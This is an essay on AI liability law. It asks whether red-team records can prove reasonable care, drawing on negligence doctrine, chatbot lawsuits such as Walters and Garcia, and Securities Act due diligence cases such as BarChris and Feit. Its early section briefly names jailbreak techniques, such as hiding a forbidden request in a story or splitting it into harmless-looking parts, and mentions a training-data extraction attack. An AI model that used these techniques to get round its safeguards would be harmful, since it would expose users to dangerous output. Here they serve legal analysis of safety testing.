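# What adversarial testing of AI models can legally prove about reasonable care

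## Red teaming, reasonable care and the due diligence defence

Red teaming, or adversarial testing, is the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI model behave harmfully, so that its developer learns of the weaknesses before anyone else does. The term comes from military and computer-security exercises in which one group plays the enemy. The large AI developers do this before they release a model, and the resulting plans, prompts, outputs, scores, findings, fixes, retests and sign-offs make up the red-team record.

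Suppose that a chatbot tells a user how to take a dangerous mixture of drugs and the user dies. The family sues, and the developer hands over four thousand pages of records. They show that testers attacked the model for six weeks and tried 400 prompts about drugs, that eleven of these produced harmful answers, and that engineers then changed the model and tried those eleven again. The developer offers the records as proof of reasonable care, meaning the conduct the law expects of a prudent person in the same position. The family's lawyer argues that the same records prove the company knew of the danger.

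American judges have barely begun to address that question for AI, but they have spent more than half a century on a similar one in securities law. A bank that sells a company's shares to the public can escape liability for the company's false statements if it proves that it investigated them reasonably. Judges in those cases have had to decide how many contracts a careful person would read and when she may rely on an outside expert. Most of the legal standards that follow come from securities law.

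### What a red team does

A red-teaming exercise starts with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the system or be harmed by it, what they want and what means they have. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, urge AI testers to borrow a second document from computer security, the rules of engagement. In it, the red team and the host (the organisation whose system is under attack) agree on the scope, the limits on the testers and what the testers will deliver at the end. A court may find this the most useful document in the file, because in it the developer wrote down, before anyone knew the results, what it thought could go wrong.

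Testers then attack the model. Some are people who type prompts by hand, including specialists such as chemists or psychologists, and others are programs that generate thousands of prompts. A tester might wrap a forbidden request in a story, or split it into parts that each look harmless. When an attempt partly works, the tester rewrites it and tries again. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, a single refusal is weak evidence that it will refuse again, so careful testers try each prompt more than once.

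A person or a second model compares each output with a written rubric and marks it harmful or not. The share marked harmful is the attack success rate, which depends heavily on the rubric. If the rubric counts an answer as safe whenever the model adds a warning, the eleven failures in the drug example could become three.

After scoring, engineers try to fix what the testers found by training the model further, filtering inputs or outputs, or withdrawing a feature. Sinha and colleagues point out that programmers can often close a conventional security hole with a small code change, whereas many well-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known remedy. Researchers have studied one of them, doctored images that fool a classifier, for over a decade with little progress. So an entry marked "resolved" in a red-team record will often mean only that the failure became rarer. The retest should measure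 how much rarer, using fresh variants of the attack as well as the original prompts. If it reuses only the original prompts, it will show only that the engineers dealt with those prompts.

In the last stage, the red team reports each weakness, demonstrating it and making a fair case for how serious it is. The host works on the remedy and decides whether to release. Reports may also go to other companies with the same problem. Sinha and colleagues describe how researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its model, which OpenAI then blocked, and how Google later released models with the same weakness. They use the case to illustrate poor coordination, but a plaintiff's lawyer could also use it to show that a hazard was public knowledge.

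Outsiders can't easily tell how closely practice follows these stages. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on red teaming in computer security. The AI papers reported no pre-engagement stage, which is when the parties would settle scope. Company files may be better than published papers. But if company practice is similar, the record is most likely to be thin on scope, which a judge would want to see first.

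People often confuse red teaming with benchmarks and audits. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions marked in a fixed way, so its scores can be used to compare two models, or the same model at different times. Red teaming has no fixed questions, and its results depend on who attacks the model and for how long, so it can reveal failures but is poor evidence that a model has none. An audit compares a company or system with a stated standard and ends in an opinion. The auditor may never attack the model, though she may well read the red-team record.

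According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026), companies preparing for the European Union's AI Act typically compile a record for each system that contains the reasons for its risk rating, threat models, red-team plans and runs, records of repairs, monitoring results and an incident playbook. The review discusses this record as a way to satisfy a regulator, but litigants would use it for a different purpose.

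### Negligence and the price of one more test

The family in the example would probably sue for negligence, among other things. A plaintiff in negligence must prove all four elements: the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care, the breach caused the injury, and the injury is a kind of damage that the law compensates.

Red-team records bear mainly on breach, but they can also bear on duty and causation. Duty depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable, which AI developers do contest. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. A test file full of simulated attackers would make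 it harder for a developer to argue that it could not have known, at least for the kind of attack in the file. Causation depends on whether a test the developer skipped would have found the fault in time for someone to act on it. If the weakness had no known remedy, the test may not have made a difference unless the developer could have held the model back.

As for breach, the best-known formula comes from Judge Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) a barge had broken loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard, and Hand asked whether the owner should have kept an attendant on it. He put the answer as algebra. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Care is lacking when

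B < P × L.

In a hypothetical application of the test, one more round of red teaming would cost $300,000, counting the testers' pay and the delay to the release. Without the round, there is a 4 per cent chance that the model causes an injury of the kind the testers would look for, and the loss would be $20 million. P × L is then $800,000, which is more than the round would cost, so a developer that skips it fails the test.

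That assumes the extra round would certainly catch the fault. If it would catch the fault only half the time, the round lowers the chance of injury by two percentage points and is worth $400,000, still more than it costs. If it would catch the fault only a quarter of the time, the round is worth $200,000, and a prudent developer may stop testing. The formula therefore never requires endless testing, but it does require more as testing gets cheaper, and programs that write their own attacks have made it much cheaper.

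Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, expect courts to get the numbers for the Hand formula from the AI system's own logged warnings and risk scores. Those numbers are usually guesswork, but a plaintiff can demand to see logs. Red-team scores look less suitable as a source. Eleven failures in 400 attempts is an attack success rate of 2.75 per cent, but the testers were trying to break the model and most users are not. On the other hand, a popular chatbot may get far more than 400 questions about drugs in a day, so even a lower failure rate could produce many failures. The attack success rate is therefore not P, the probability of harm, and a developer who wants to use it as P has to explain how to estimate one from the other. Juries seldom see the formula in any case. Judges usually tell them instead to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done.

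Mukherjee and Chang are more certain about a developer that never tested, and think that failure to do rigorous red teaming would be strong evidence of breach. Doing it is not necessarily strong evidence of care, because, as the same article points out, courts have long let plaintiffs use a manufacturer's internal studies to show that it knew of a danger. In *Toole v. Baxter Healthcare*, for example, a federal appeals court allowed this use of a company's own study of breast implant risks. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), which is mainly about criminal law, argues similarly that red teaming results could show that an AI developer knew its model would help with certain crimes. The eleven failures in the drug example are evidence of both diligence and knowledge, and which counts for more depends on what the company did after finding them.

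### What courts have decided so far

As of mid-October 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a red-team record proves reasonable care. The closest decision is a defamation judgment from Georgia.

The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT, asked by a journalist to summarise a lawsuit, falsely described him as accused of embezzlement. His lawyer argued, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*, that a prudent man would not release a system that makes up falsehoods about people. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), sets out three separate grounds for the ruling, one of which concerns care. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, while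 OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing mistaken output. The judge also held that knowing a product will sometimes err does not make its maker negligent, because otherwise no amount of care would be enough for a company that runs a language model.

The ruling offers developers some comfort, because the judge gave weight to proof of effort before release and refused to infer carelessness from a bad output alone. But that proof was an expert's account of OpenAI's work on errors, which Walters did not try to rebut. The judge therefore had no occasion to ask how many prompts anyone had tried, or whether the testing covered the kind of falsehood at issue. The law professor Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the suit was so weak that the opinion offers only limited insight. Walters had also admitted that he suffered no damage.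 Given these facts, and because it comes from a trial court, the ruling is weak precedent for a case about a death.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Florida let most of the claims go forward in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, at which a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so she did not consider the defendant's test files. Settlements in the suits against the company have since left larger questions open, including whether a chatbot is a product and whether the First Amendment protects its output, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*.

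The first real contest over testing may come in San Francisco. California has brought together suits from several counties over OpenAI's GPT-4o model, as the plaintiffs' lawyers announced in Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. The complaints include negligent design. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes one, over the death of a user named Shamblin, which alleges that ChatGPT lacked feasible safeguards such as a true refusal to continue a conversation about self-harm. An obvious question would be whether OpenAI tested for such conversations and what it found. But a ruling on the evidence could be a long way off. The judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), and Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in the same court in October.

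### Why Congress made underwriters liable

AI cases provide little guidance, so Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is a useful comparison. Congress passed the Act after the 1929 stock market crash. A House committee had reported that half of the roughly $50 billion in securities sold in the United States in the decade after the First World War had proved worthless. Buyers had relied on what sellers told them and could not check it.

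The Act requires an issuer, the company whose securities are for sale, to file a public disclosure document called a registration statement. Section 11 gives buyers a claim if that document contained a materially false statement or was misleading because it left something out. They need not prove that anybody was careless, and the issuer has almost no defence. Congress also made others liable, including the underwriter, the bank that sells the securities to the public. The bank did not write the issuer's accounts, but liability gives it a reason to use two powers that an ordinary buyer lacks. It can demand to see the contracts behind the accounts, and it can refuse to sell the securities.

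But if underwriters were liable for every false statement, however carefully they had investigated, they would have less reason to investigate. They might simply charge more and treat lawsuits as a cost of business. So under the Act's due diligence defence, an underwriter escapes liability if it proves that it made a reasonable investigation and, as a result, reasonably believed the statements were true. Congress first set the standard at that of a fiduciary, a person bound to put another's interests first. In 1934, after bankers complained, it lowered the standard to that of "a prudent man in the management of his own property".

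Section 11 is useful here as a source of worked examples, although it does not cover injuries and the family in the drug case could not sue under it. Since *BarChris*, the 1968 decision that first examined the due diligence defence closely, judges have gone through investigators' files and ruled on whether the work was good enough. No judge has yet done this with a red-team record. The comparison is imperfect because an underwriter checks somebody else's claims, while a developer that red-teams its own model is checking its own work.

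### Evidence, defence or presumption

In a negligence case, a company's test records are evidence, not a defence in the strict sense. The jury weighs them with everything else and may decide to ignore them, as with the expert testimony in *Walters*. The burden of proof stays on the plaintiff throughout. Lawyers and commentators speak loosely when they say that test records "protect" a company. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*, a commentary on the *Garcia* ruling, advises AI companies to record their results as "a crucial defense" in case of a lawsuit.

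Section 11 is the model for a complete defence, which ends the claim if the defendant proves it, even though the statement was false and the buyer lost money. Lawyers call it an affirmative defence because the defendant must plead and prove it. In one respect, this is worse for the defendant than using the testing only as evidence. Suppose that the four thousand pages leave the court evenly balanced on whether the drug testing was adequate. In a negligence case the family loses, because it had to prove that the testing was inadequate. If the developer had to prove a defence of reasonable testing, it would lose on the same pages, because gaps in the file hurt whichever side has the burden of proof.

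Under a presumption, once a party proves one fact, the court must treat a second as true unless the other side rebuts it. A legislature could provide that a developer that tests to a recognised standard is presumed to have taken reasonable care. The developer would still have to prove that it did the testing, but the plaintiff would then have to show why the testing was not enough. Some states have begun to give testing broadly similar legal effects.

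Presumptions can also run against the developer. The old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") covers accidents that ordinarily happen only through negligence, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window on to a passer-by. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) presents it as a possible tool for AI cases and says it shifts the burden of proof to the defendant, but in most American states it only permits the jury to infer negligence. It also fits AI badly. If some weaknesses have no known remedy, as the red-teaming literature indicates, then harmful outputs can happen without negligence, and a court cannot presume negligence from the output alone.

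A narrower version may have better prospects. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that when an AI agent's logs are missing or self-serving, a court may draw an adverse inference against the party that controlled the logging, or make that party prove its case. Courts can already tell a jury to assume that evidence a party destroyed on purpose was unfavourable to that party. The proposal would extend this to logs that the developer never built the system to keep.

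## Who may plead the defence, and where an AI developer would stand

Almost everyone who takes part in a share offering may plead the due diligence defence, but the issuer may not. An AI developer testing its own model is in much the same position as an issuer checking its own accounts.

### Section 11 and Section 12

Under Section 11 of the U.S. Securities Act of 1933, buyers of a security can sue over a false registration statement. They can sue the people who signed it, the issuer's directors, the underwriters, and any accountant, engineer or other professional who agreed to be named in it as having prepared or certified part of it. The professional is liable only for that part. Buyers' lawyers tend to sue all of these parties. In *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968), buyers of bonds issued by a builder of bowling alleys sued defendants including the company, its nine directors,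 eight investment banks and the auditors.

Subsection (b) sets out the defences and expressly excludes the issuer from them. A director or underwriter must have finished her investigation and formed her belief by the day the statement takes effect, so she can't remedy an inadequate investigation afterwards. The defence fails if she honestly believed the statement but didn't check it, or if she investigated thoroughly but should have doubted it given what she found.

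The test is lighter for passages that rest on an expert's authority, such as audited accounts. A defendant who isn't the expert need only prove that she did not believe the passage untrue and had no reasonable ground to believe it untrue. This reliance defence requires no investigation, although the expert herself must still have made one.

The issuer can argue that the buyer knew the truth or that something else caused the loss, but not that it was careful. In *In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2004), executives of a telephone company had run a secret accounting fraud, which the banks said had deceived both them and the company's auditor. Judge Denise Cote of the federal court in Manhattan held that the banks could rely on their own care only if they showed that they had investigated diligently. In *Federal Housing Finance Agency v. Nomura Holding America, Inc* (2014), a case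 about mortgage-backed securities, she noted that the companies that counted as issuers had no due diligence defence under Section 11.

Section 12(a)(2) of the same Act lets issuers plead reasonable care. It covers false statements in a prospectus or in a seller's spoken pitch, and requires the seller to refund the buyer, with interest, in exchange for the security. The seller has a defence if it proves that it did not know of the falsehood and could not have discovered it with reasonable care. There is no exception for issuers, so a company selling its own securities can use this defence. It could therefore offer its record of checks on a false sentence as a defence to a claim under section 12(a)(2), but not to a claim over the same sentence in its registration statement. Congress evidently thought a company could investigate itself, but chose to make the issuer liable for the registration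 statement however carefully it had checked.

### More access, more to investigate

Some defendants who may plead the defence find it much harder to prove than others. The clearest example is *Feit v. Leasco Data Processing Equipment Corporation* (1971), in which Judge Jack Weinstein of the federal court in Brooklyn applied the defence to both insiders and outside banks over the same omission.

In 1968 Leasco, a computer company, offered its own securities to the shareholders of the insurer Reliance in exchange for their shares. Leasco wanted Reliance's "surplus surplus", a pool of liquid assets that the insurance business did not need. It had estimates of $80 million, $100 million and $125 million for the pool, but gave the shareholders none of them. Judge Weinstein held that the omission was material, which left Leasco, as issuer, without a defence.

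Three directors argued that nobody could have produced a reliable figure, because Reliance's chief, Roberts, was hostile and would not supply the data. That had been true in July, but Roberts made peace with Leasco on 1 August, on terms that profited him, and the registration statement did not take effect until 19 August. Roberts testified that he could have produced an estimate "damn quickly". The directors never asked him, hired an insurance consultant or told an employee to attempt the calculation. Weinstein found all three liable.

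The two banks that managed the offer also believed that nobody could calculate the figure, but they escaped liability. They had studied Leasco's audit and an actuary's report on Reliance, questioned Leasco's main bank, and gone through the draft statement line by line. When Leasco told them that Roberts would not cooperate, they checked this against his letters to his shareholders. After the dispute ended, they received a copy of a letter to the SEC, dated 13 August, stating that Reliance's officials had declined to provide information. Weinstein thought the banks had "just barely" proved their defence and said the finding might have gone the other way.

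Weinstein wrote that what counts as a reasonable investigation depends on a defendant's involvement, expertise and access to the facts. The SEC later listed similar circumstances in its Rule 176. Weinstein thought the standard for directors who run the company was so strict that they would be liable in "practically all cases of misrepresentation". Hodes, one of the three directors, was a partner in an outside law firm and held no management post, but Weinstein treated him as an insider because he had worked on the takeover from the start and had prepared the registration statement.

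An AI safety director who wrote "we cannot measure how often the model fails in long conversations" would be in a weak position if nobody had tried to measure it. But a customer who had asked for the measurement, and been told in writing by the developer that it was impossible, might reasonably believe that.

### Which AI companies resemble an underwriter

A developer that tests its own model is an insider on Weinstein's scale. It has better access than any underwriter and can hold the model back, but it also chooses the testers and the scope of the tests, and it profits from a clean result.

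A deployer has the opposite problem. A hospital that puts another company's chatbot on its website did not train the model and can decline to use it, but it may see only the model's answers and a summary of the developer's tests. *Feit* suggests that poor access reduces what the hospital has to find out but doesn't excuse it from asking. A distributor, such as a cloud service that offers hundreds of models, is further removed and may know little about how any one customer will use them.

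An outside evaluator resembles the accountant more than the underwriter. It usually can't stop a release, and it would be odd to hold it responsible for more than it examined. Under Section 11, an accountant can be held liable only for the part she certified, and only if she consented to be named in the document. An evaluator whose report the developer quotes without permission would have a good argument that it should not be liable either.

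Investors fit the comparison worst. Shareholders are not ordinarily liable for a company's wrongs, so an investor who only puts in money seldom needs a defence, and her due diligence protects her own money.

These positions can shift, as Hodes's did. A hospital that retrains the model on its own patient messages takes on some of the developer's role, and Mukherjee and Chang treat companies that fine-tune a model as a separate group when dividing fault. Corporate ties also blur the positions. A bank may underwrite securities that its sister company created, as happened in *Nomura*, and it is then independent largely in name only.

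### A standard of investigation, not a rule of liability

A developer's lawyer would object that none of this settles who should pay when a chatbot hurts somebody. Congress made issuers liable without fault for one kind of wrong, a false statement in a document filed to sell securities. Most people who sue AI companies allege other harms, such as a death, a psychological breakdown or lost savings. A model's dangerous advice about drugs is not a false statement by its developer about the model, and Congress has not made developers pay for every such answer.

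The objection is right about liability. A developer sued for negligence may offer its tests as evidence of care even if it closely resembles an issuer, and under Section 12(a)(2) even an issuer can do something similar. Weinstein's remark about insiders concerned cases in which the company had told investors something false or incomplete. The closest AI equivalent is a false claim about a model's safety, so the remark doesn't apply to every harmful output.

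The comparison is still useful for judging an investigation against what a prudent person with the same access and expertise would have checked. But the Section 11 standard may be too low for an AI developer. It requires the care a prudent person takes of her own property, and people are free to take chances with their own property. Under Section 11, a buyer can recover no more than the price at which the security was offered to the public. The loss from a death has no such limit, and the person who dies did not choose how much testing to do. A judge would therefore have reason to expect more checking from the developer of a medical chatbot than from a bank selling bonds.

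### Who has to prove what

Plaintiffs who sue for negligence often add a claim in strict product liability, as the parents did in *Raine v. OpenAI*. On that claim, the plaintiff must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the seller was careless. Under the traditional rule, a seller is liable even if it took all possible care.

Testing still matters because it bears on whether the product was defective. In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk. Suppose engineers tried a filter that stopped nine of the eleven harmful answers in the drug example, but the company left it out because it slowed the chatbot down. The retest would then be the plaintiff's best proof that a safer design existed. Some states, including Florida, let the jury consider instead whether the product was more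 dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, and internal tests matter less to that question. Tests also matter when the claim is that the company failed to warn users, because a company that found a danger in testing will struggle to explain why it did not disclose it.

Misrepresentation is the closest of these claims to securities law. If a developer advertises that its model refuses dangerous medical requests, and a customer relies on this and suffers a loss, the customer can sue for negligent misrepresentation. The customer has to prove that the statement was false and that the developer made it without reasonable care. The test file shows what evidence the developer had for the statement. *Acting with AI* proposes applying the same claim to the model's own advice when a person acts on an answer that looks authoritative, as when a lawyer cites court decisions that ChatGPT made up.

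| Claim | Who has to prove what about care | Use of a red-team record |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The plaintiff proves a lack of care | Evidence for either side |
| Strict product liability | Nobody; the plaintiff proves a defect | Evidence of a safer design, or of a danger that called for a warning |
| Negligent misrepresentation | The plaintiff proves that the speaker was careless | Evidence of the basis for a safety claim |
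| Section 11, against the issuer | Nobody; care is no defence | None on care; possibly some on the cause of the loss |
| Section 11, against others | The defendant proves investigation and belief | Part of the investigation, if the false statement concerned safety |
| Section 12(a)(2) | The seller proves that it could not have known | The same, and open to the issuer |

According to *Acting with AI*, a California law, AB 316, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself simply by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Developers and deployers therefore have more reason to produce evidence of what their own people did.

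### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability applies only to products, and a central dispute in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025) was whether a chatbot is one. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after months of conversation with characters on the company's app. She sued, and the company argued that the app was a service.

Judge Conway observed that courts do not generally treat words and ideas as products and that they disagree about whether social media platforms are products. She looked to a Florida trial court's decision about Lyft, in which the plaintiff had been hit by a Lyft driver and blamed the app for distracting drivers. The Florida court had classed the app as a product because the complaint concerned a defect in the app and not the information it carried. Garcia's complaint was partly about content, including what the characters told her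 son about sex and suicide. But she also attacked design choices, alleging that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or block indecent content, and had characters programmed to stammer and hesitate like people. Conway ruled that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it.

Red teams mostly record what a model writes, and under this ruling a log of harmful answers would not by itself prove a defective product. The log would help a plaintiff more if it tied the answers to a design choice, for example by showing that the characters encouraged self-harm less often once engineers removed the human mannerisms. Making that connection may not be hard, since Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

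On negligence, she found that the defendants owed a duty on the facts alleged, because by releasing the app they created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. The duty did not arise from custody of the boy, which they did not have. She relied on Garcia's many allegations that the defendants knew of the dangers. A developer's own test results could support the same argument.

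Google was also a defendant, and it was easier to sue than a passive investor with no research of its own would have been. It described itself as an investor in Character Technologies and a supplier of services. Garcia alleged that the startup's founders had first built the underlying model at Google, that Google had supplied computing power the app could not run without, and that Google employees had already researched the dangers of such models. Conway let the claims against Google proceed, both as the maker of a component and for aiding and abetting. She thought that the research, if Garcia could prove it, went beyond ignored red flags and could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective.

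No jury tested any of this, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies did not disclose the terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). The free-speech group FIRE, which criticises the ruling in its summary of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, notes that defendants have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, raised the possibility that such early wins give plaintiffs false hope. Other judges may, but need not, adopt Conway's distinction between the app and its words.

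### One test file, three defendants

The drug example shows how much depends on who offers the record. The file is the same as before, but this time a hospital put the model on its website to answer patients' questions, an outside evaluator ran the six weeks of tests for the developer, and the user who died was a patient of the hospital. The family sues the hospital, the evaluator and the developer, and each offers the file as proof of care.

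The developer set the scope of the tests, learned of the eleven failures, and could have retrained the model or delayed it. In a negligence claim, the family still has to prove carelessness, and six weeks of testing is a respectable answer. The developer's weak point will be anything it could easily have checked but didn't. If its staff assumed that nobody could test for drug advice in long conversations, and never tried, they are in the position of the Leasco directors. Against a strict liability claim, the developer can use the file only to argue that the design was sound or the warning adequate, not to prove care.

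The file's value to the hospital depends on when the hospital received it. If its lawyers obtained the file after the death, it is no evidence of the hospital's care, because nobody there had read it when the chatbot went live. If the hospital's pharmacists read it before then, it helps the hospital, but their expertise also raises the standard of care. They should have noticed if none of the 400 prompts mentioned the blood thinner that many of their patients take. They could not retrain the model, but they could have tried fifty questions of their own or kept the chatbot away from questions about dosage. If they had asked the developer for more tests and been refused, the letter would help the hospital, much as the letter of 13 August helped the banks in *Feit*, although a refusal is also a reason not to use the model. The hospital is less exposed to strict liability, because most states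 treat hospitals as service providers, not product sellers.

The evaluator may not need the file, because its contract was with the developer and the family must first persuade the court that the evaluator owed the patient a duty. A court might find a duty if the evaluator had taken on a safety task meant to protect users, and the developer or the hospital had relied on its work. In that case the file is good evidence, because it shows exactly what the evaluator did. The evaluator would have to defend its choice of prompts and its scoring, so far as these were its own decisions. It would not have to explain what the engineers did with the eleven failures, unless it had also signed off on the retest.

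If a legislature applied the Section 11 scheme to injuries from AI, with the developer as issuer, the developer would be liable whatever the file contained, while the hospital and the evaluator would each have to prove a reasonable investigation. A statute modelled on Section 12(a)(2) would let the developer use its testing as a defence too, but the developer would have to prove that reasonable care could not have revealed the danger, which would be difficult with eleven harmful answers in its own file.

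## What makes an investigation reasonable

The wording of Section 11 would be of little help to a hospital or an evaluator that had to prove it investigated reasonably. The U.S. Code requires only the care that a prudent man would take with his own property, and judges have had to work out what that involves.

To establish the defence, a defendant must prove the investigation, the reasonable ground for belief and the belief itself. In *WorldCom*, Judge Cote looked up "investigation" in dictionaries from 1934 and 1993 and concluded that it had consistently meant a thorough or searching inquiry.

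*BarChris* is still the best guide to the three parts. No earlier decision dealt directly with the defence, so Judge Edward McLean went through the defendants one by one and explained what each should have done.

### The bowling-alley builder

BarChris built bowling alleys. Vitolo and Pugliese had founded the business as a partnership in 1946. Automatic pin-setting machines made bowling popular in the 1950s, and the company's sales grew from about $800,000 in 1956 to more than $8.5 million in 1960. This growth increased its need for cash, because a customer paid only a small deposit before the alley was finished. He then gave BarChris notes promising to pay the rest over several years. BarChris sold most of these notes at a discount to a finance company called Talcott, which could make BarChris buy notes back if the customer defaulted.

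In May 1961 BarChris raised about $3.3 million by selling bonds to the public. Some of its customers were already behind on their payments, and the industry turned out to have built too many bowling alleys. BarChris filed for bankruptcy protection in October 1962.

The bondholders sued over the prospectus, the part of the registration statement that buyers receive. McLean found that, as of the spring of 1961, it was wrong or misleading on most of the important points. A careful reader of the company's papers could have discovered nearly all of these problems.

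| Subject | What the prospectus told buyers | What was true | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfilled orders, March 1961 | $6,905,000 | At most $2,415,000 | Customers' contracts |
| Sales, first quarter of 1961 | $2,138,455 | $1,618,645 | Minutes of the subsidiaries |
| Possible liability on leased alleys | About $825,000 | At least $1,443,853 | Agreements with Talcott |
| Loans from officers | All repaid | $386,615 still owing | The company's books |
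| Use of the new money | A new plant, equipment and more building | Over $1 million for existing debts | Bills and cheques the company was holding back |
| Customers' bad notes | BarChris had bought back under 0.5 per cent | Talcott was pressing it over four customers who owed more than $1.35 million | Talcott's letters of April and May |

The orders were the worst of these. Almost half of the false amount came from six forms that a man named Tumminello had signed as president of companies that did not exist. Each form referred to attached specifications, but there were none, and he had paid no deposit. BarChris's lawyer had told its officers that the forms were not enforceable contracts.

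McLean treated some errors as immaterial. The prospectus also overstated 1960 sales by $653,900, but he thought that an investor attracted by the company's growth would not have cared, because sales that year were still more than two and a half times those of 1959.

### Insiders, newcomers and a lawyer

Russo, who ran the company, and Kircher, its treasurer, could not show that they believed the prospectus was true, because they knew the facts. Kircher argued that he had never worked on a registration statement before, that he had truthfully answered every question the lawyers put to him, and that it was their fault if they had asked the wrong ones. McLean found that Kircher had withheld information, and that the argument would have failed even if he had been frank, since he must have known that parts of the prospectus were untrue. An engineer who knows of a weakness in a model and waits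 to see whether the red team asks about it is in much the same position.

Auslander and Rose believed the prospectus but had not investigated it. They joined the board a month before the sale. Auslander, who chaired a bank, had run what amounted to a credit check on BarChris, and Rose had read an early draft of the prospectus for about ten minutes. Otherwise they relied on Russo and Vitolo, who assured them that everything in the prospectus was correct. Judge McLean held that being new to the board did not excuse them.

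Grant was both a director and the company's outside lawyer, and he drafted the prospectus. McLean thought he was honest and accepted that the officers had misled him. But Grant had copied much of the text from earlier documents, and some statements that were accurate in January were false by May. In March he asked the officers whether the company still owed them money, and they told him it did not. He did not ask again after two of them lent it another $275,000 in April.

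Grant argued that a ruling against him would force every company lawyer to audit his own client. McLean agreed that an audit would be too much to expect, but did not think it unreasonable to require "a check of matters easily verifiable". Grant had never read the agreements with Talcott or asked to see the contracts behind the $6.9 million in orders. McLean advised testing "oral information by examining the original written record".

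### The underwriters' questions

The bank Drexel led the underwriters, and the others relied on it and did nothing themselves. Coleman, a Drexel partner, and Ballard, the underwriters' lawyer, went over drafts with the company in three long meetings in March.

Ballard and Coleman asked good questions. Ballard told the company that its figure for orders had to be "hard and fast" and not "puffy". The two men asked whether BarChris built alleys without a customer's contract, and whether it might have to take alleys back from customers who could not pay. They believed Kircher when he answered no to both.

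In April Ballard sent a junior colleague, Stanton, to read the company's minutes and major contracts. Stanton had qualified as a lawyer three months earlier, and he stayed for one day. The only "major contract" he could later remember seeing was an insurance policy. He learned that nobody had written up the minutes of some executive committee meetings. Kircher said the committee had discussed only routine matters, and Ballard did not pursue it, although he knew from experience how important such minutes can be. Kircher had full notes of those meetings, which recorded a long discussion of customers who were not paying and a report that BarChris was building, or about to build, twelve alleys for which it had no contracts.

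McLean held that an underwriter cannot just question a company and accept answers that would be satisfactory if they were true. The company's officers want the underwriter to sell its securities, so they have a reason to sound optimistic. If the underwriter could take their word, investors would gain nothing from its liability. Underwriters must make "some reasonable attempt to verify the data submitted to them". McLean declined to say how far they must go in every case, calling it a matter of degree, but Ballard had made almost no attempt. Drexel had left its lawyers to check the facts, so it was responsible for their failure.

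*In re Software Toolworks* (1994), which Cote discusses, shows that an investigation can be reasonable on one subject and open to question on another. The underwriters had checked a software company's account of its Nintendo business by confirming its returns policy with customers and surveying shops about prices, and they won on that subject without a trial. But the company had also booked $7 million in large sales late in the process, and the underwriters had done little more than accept its assurances that those sales were genuine. The appeals court sent that part of the case back for trial.

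### A sound plan, poorly carried out

BarChris's auditor, Peat Marwick, had to defend its work on the 1960 accounts. Berardi did most of that work. He was about thirty, was not yet a certified public accountant and had never led an audit.

McLean tried not to judge Berardi with hindsight. Berardi had tested the company's estimates for unfinished alleys against the profit on eleven finished ones. The bondholders objected that a different group of finished alleys would have produced a lower figure. McLean replied that another group might have produced a higher one, and he accepted the method. He also excused Berardi for treating one alley as sold when BarChris had only leased it out, because there was no evidence that any record would have alerted him to the error.

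The judge was less forgiving about a bowling alley that Berardi counted as sold when BarChris was still running it. Berardi recorded the sale of "Heavenly Lanes" for $330,000, but this was the same alley as "Capitol Lanes". The company's papers mentioned that Capitol Lanes paid rent, held insurance and had received money for the "operation of alley". The question was close, but the judge ruled against the auditor because the auditor had the burden of proof.

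In May 1961 Berardi went back to see whether anything important had changed since the audit. Peat Marwick's written programme for this review called for reading committee minutes, examining the more important financial records, and asking about changes to major contracts. McLean found that the programme met professional standards. Berardi spent 20½ hours on the review. He read only the board's minutes, because he did not know there was an executive committee, and the only important financial record he examined was a trial balance. He looked at no contracts, and McLean found him "too easily satisfied with glib answers".

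A good test plan can hurt a developer whose testers do not follow it. The plaintiff's lawyer can ask what the testers did about each item, and the developer cannot easily argue that a step was unnecessary when its own staff put it in the plan.

### Rule 176 and the pressure of time

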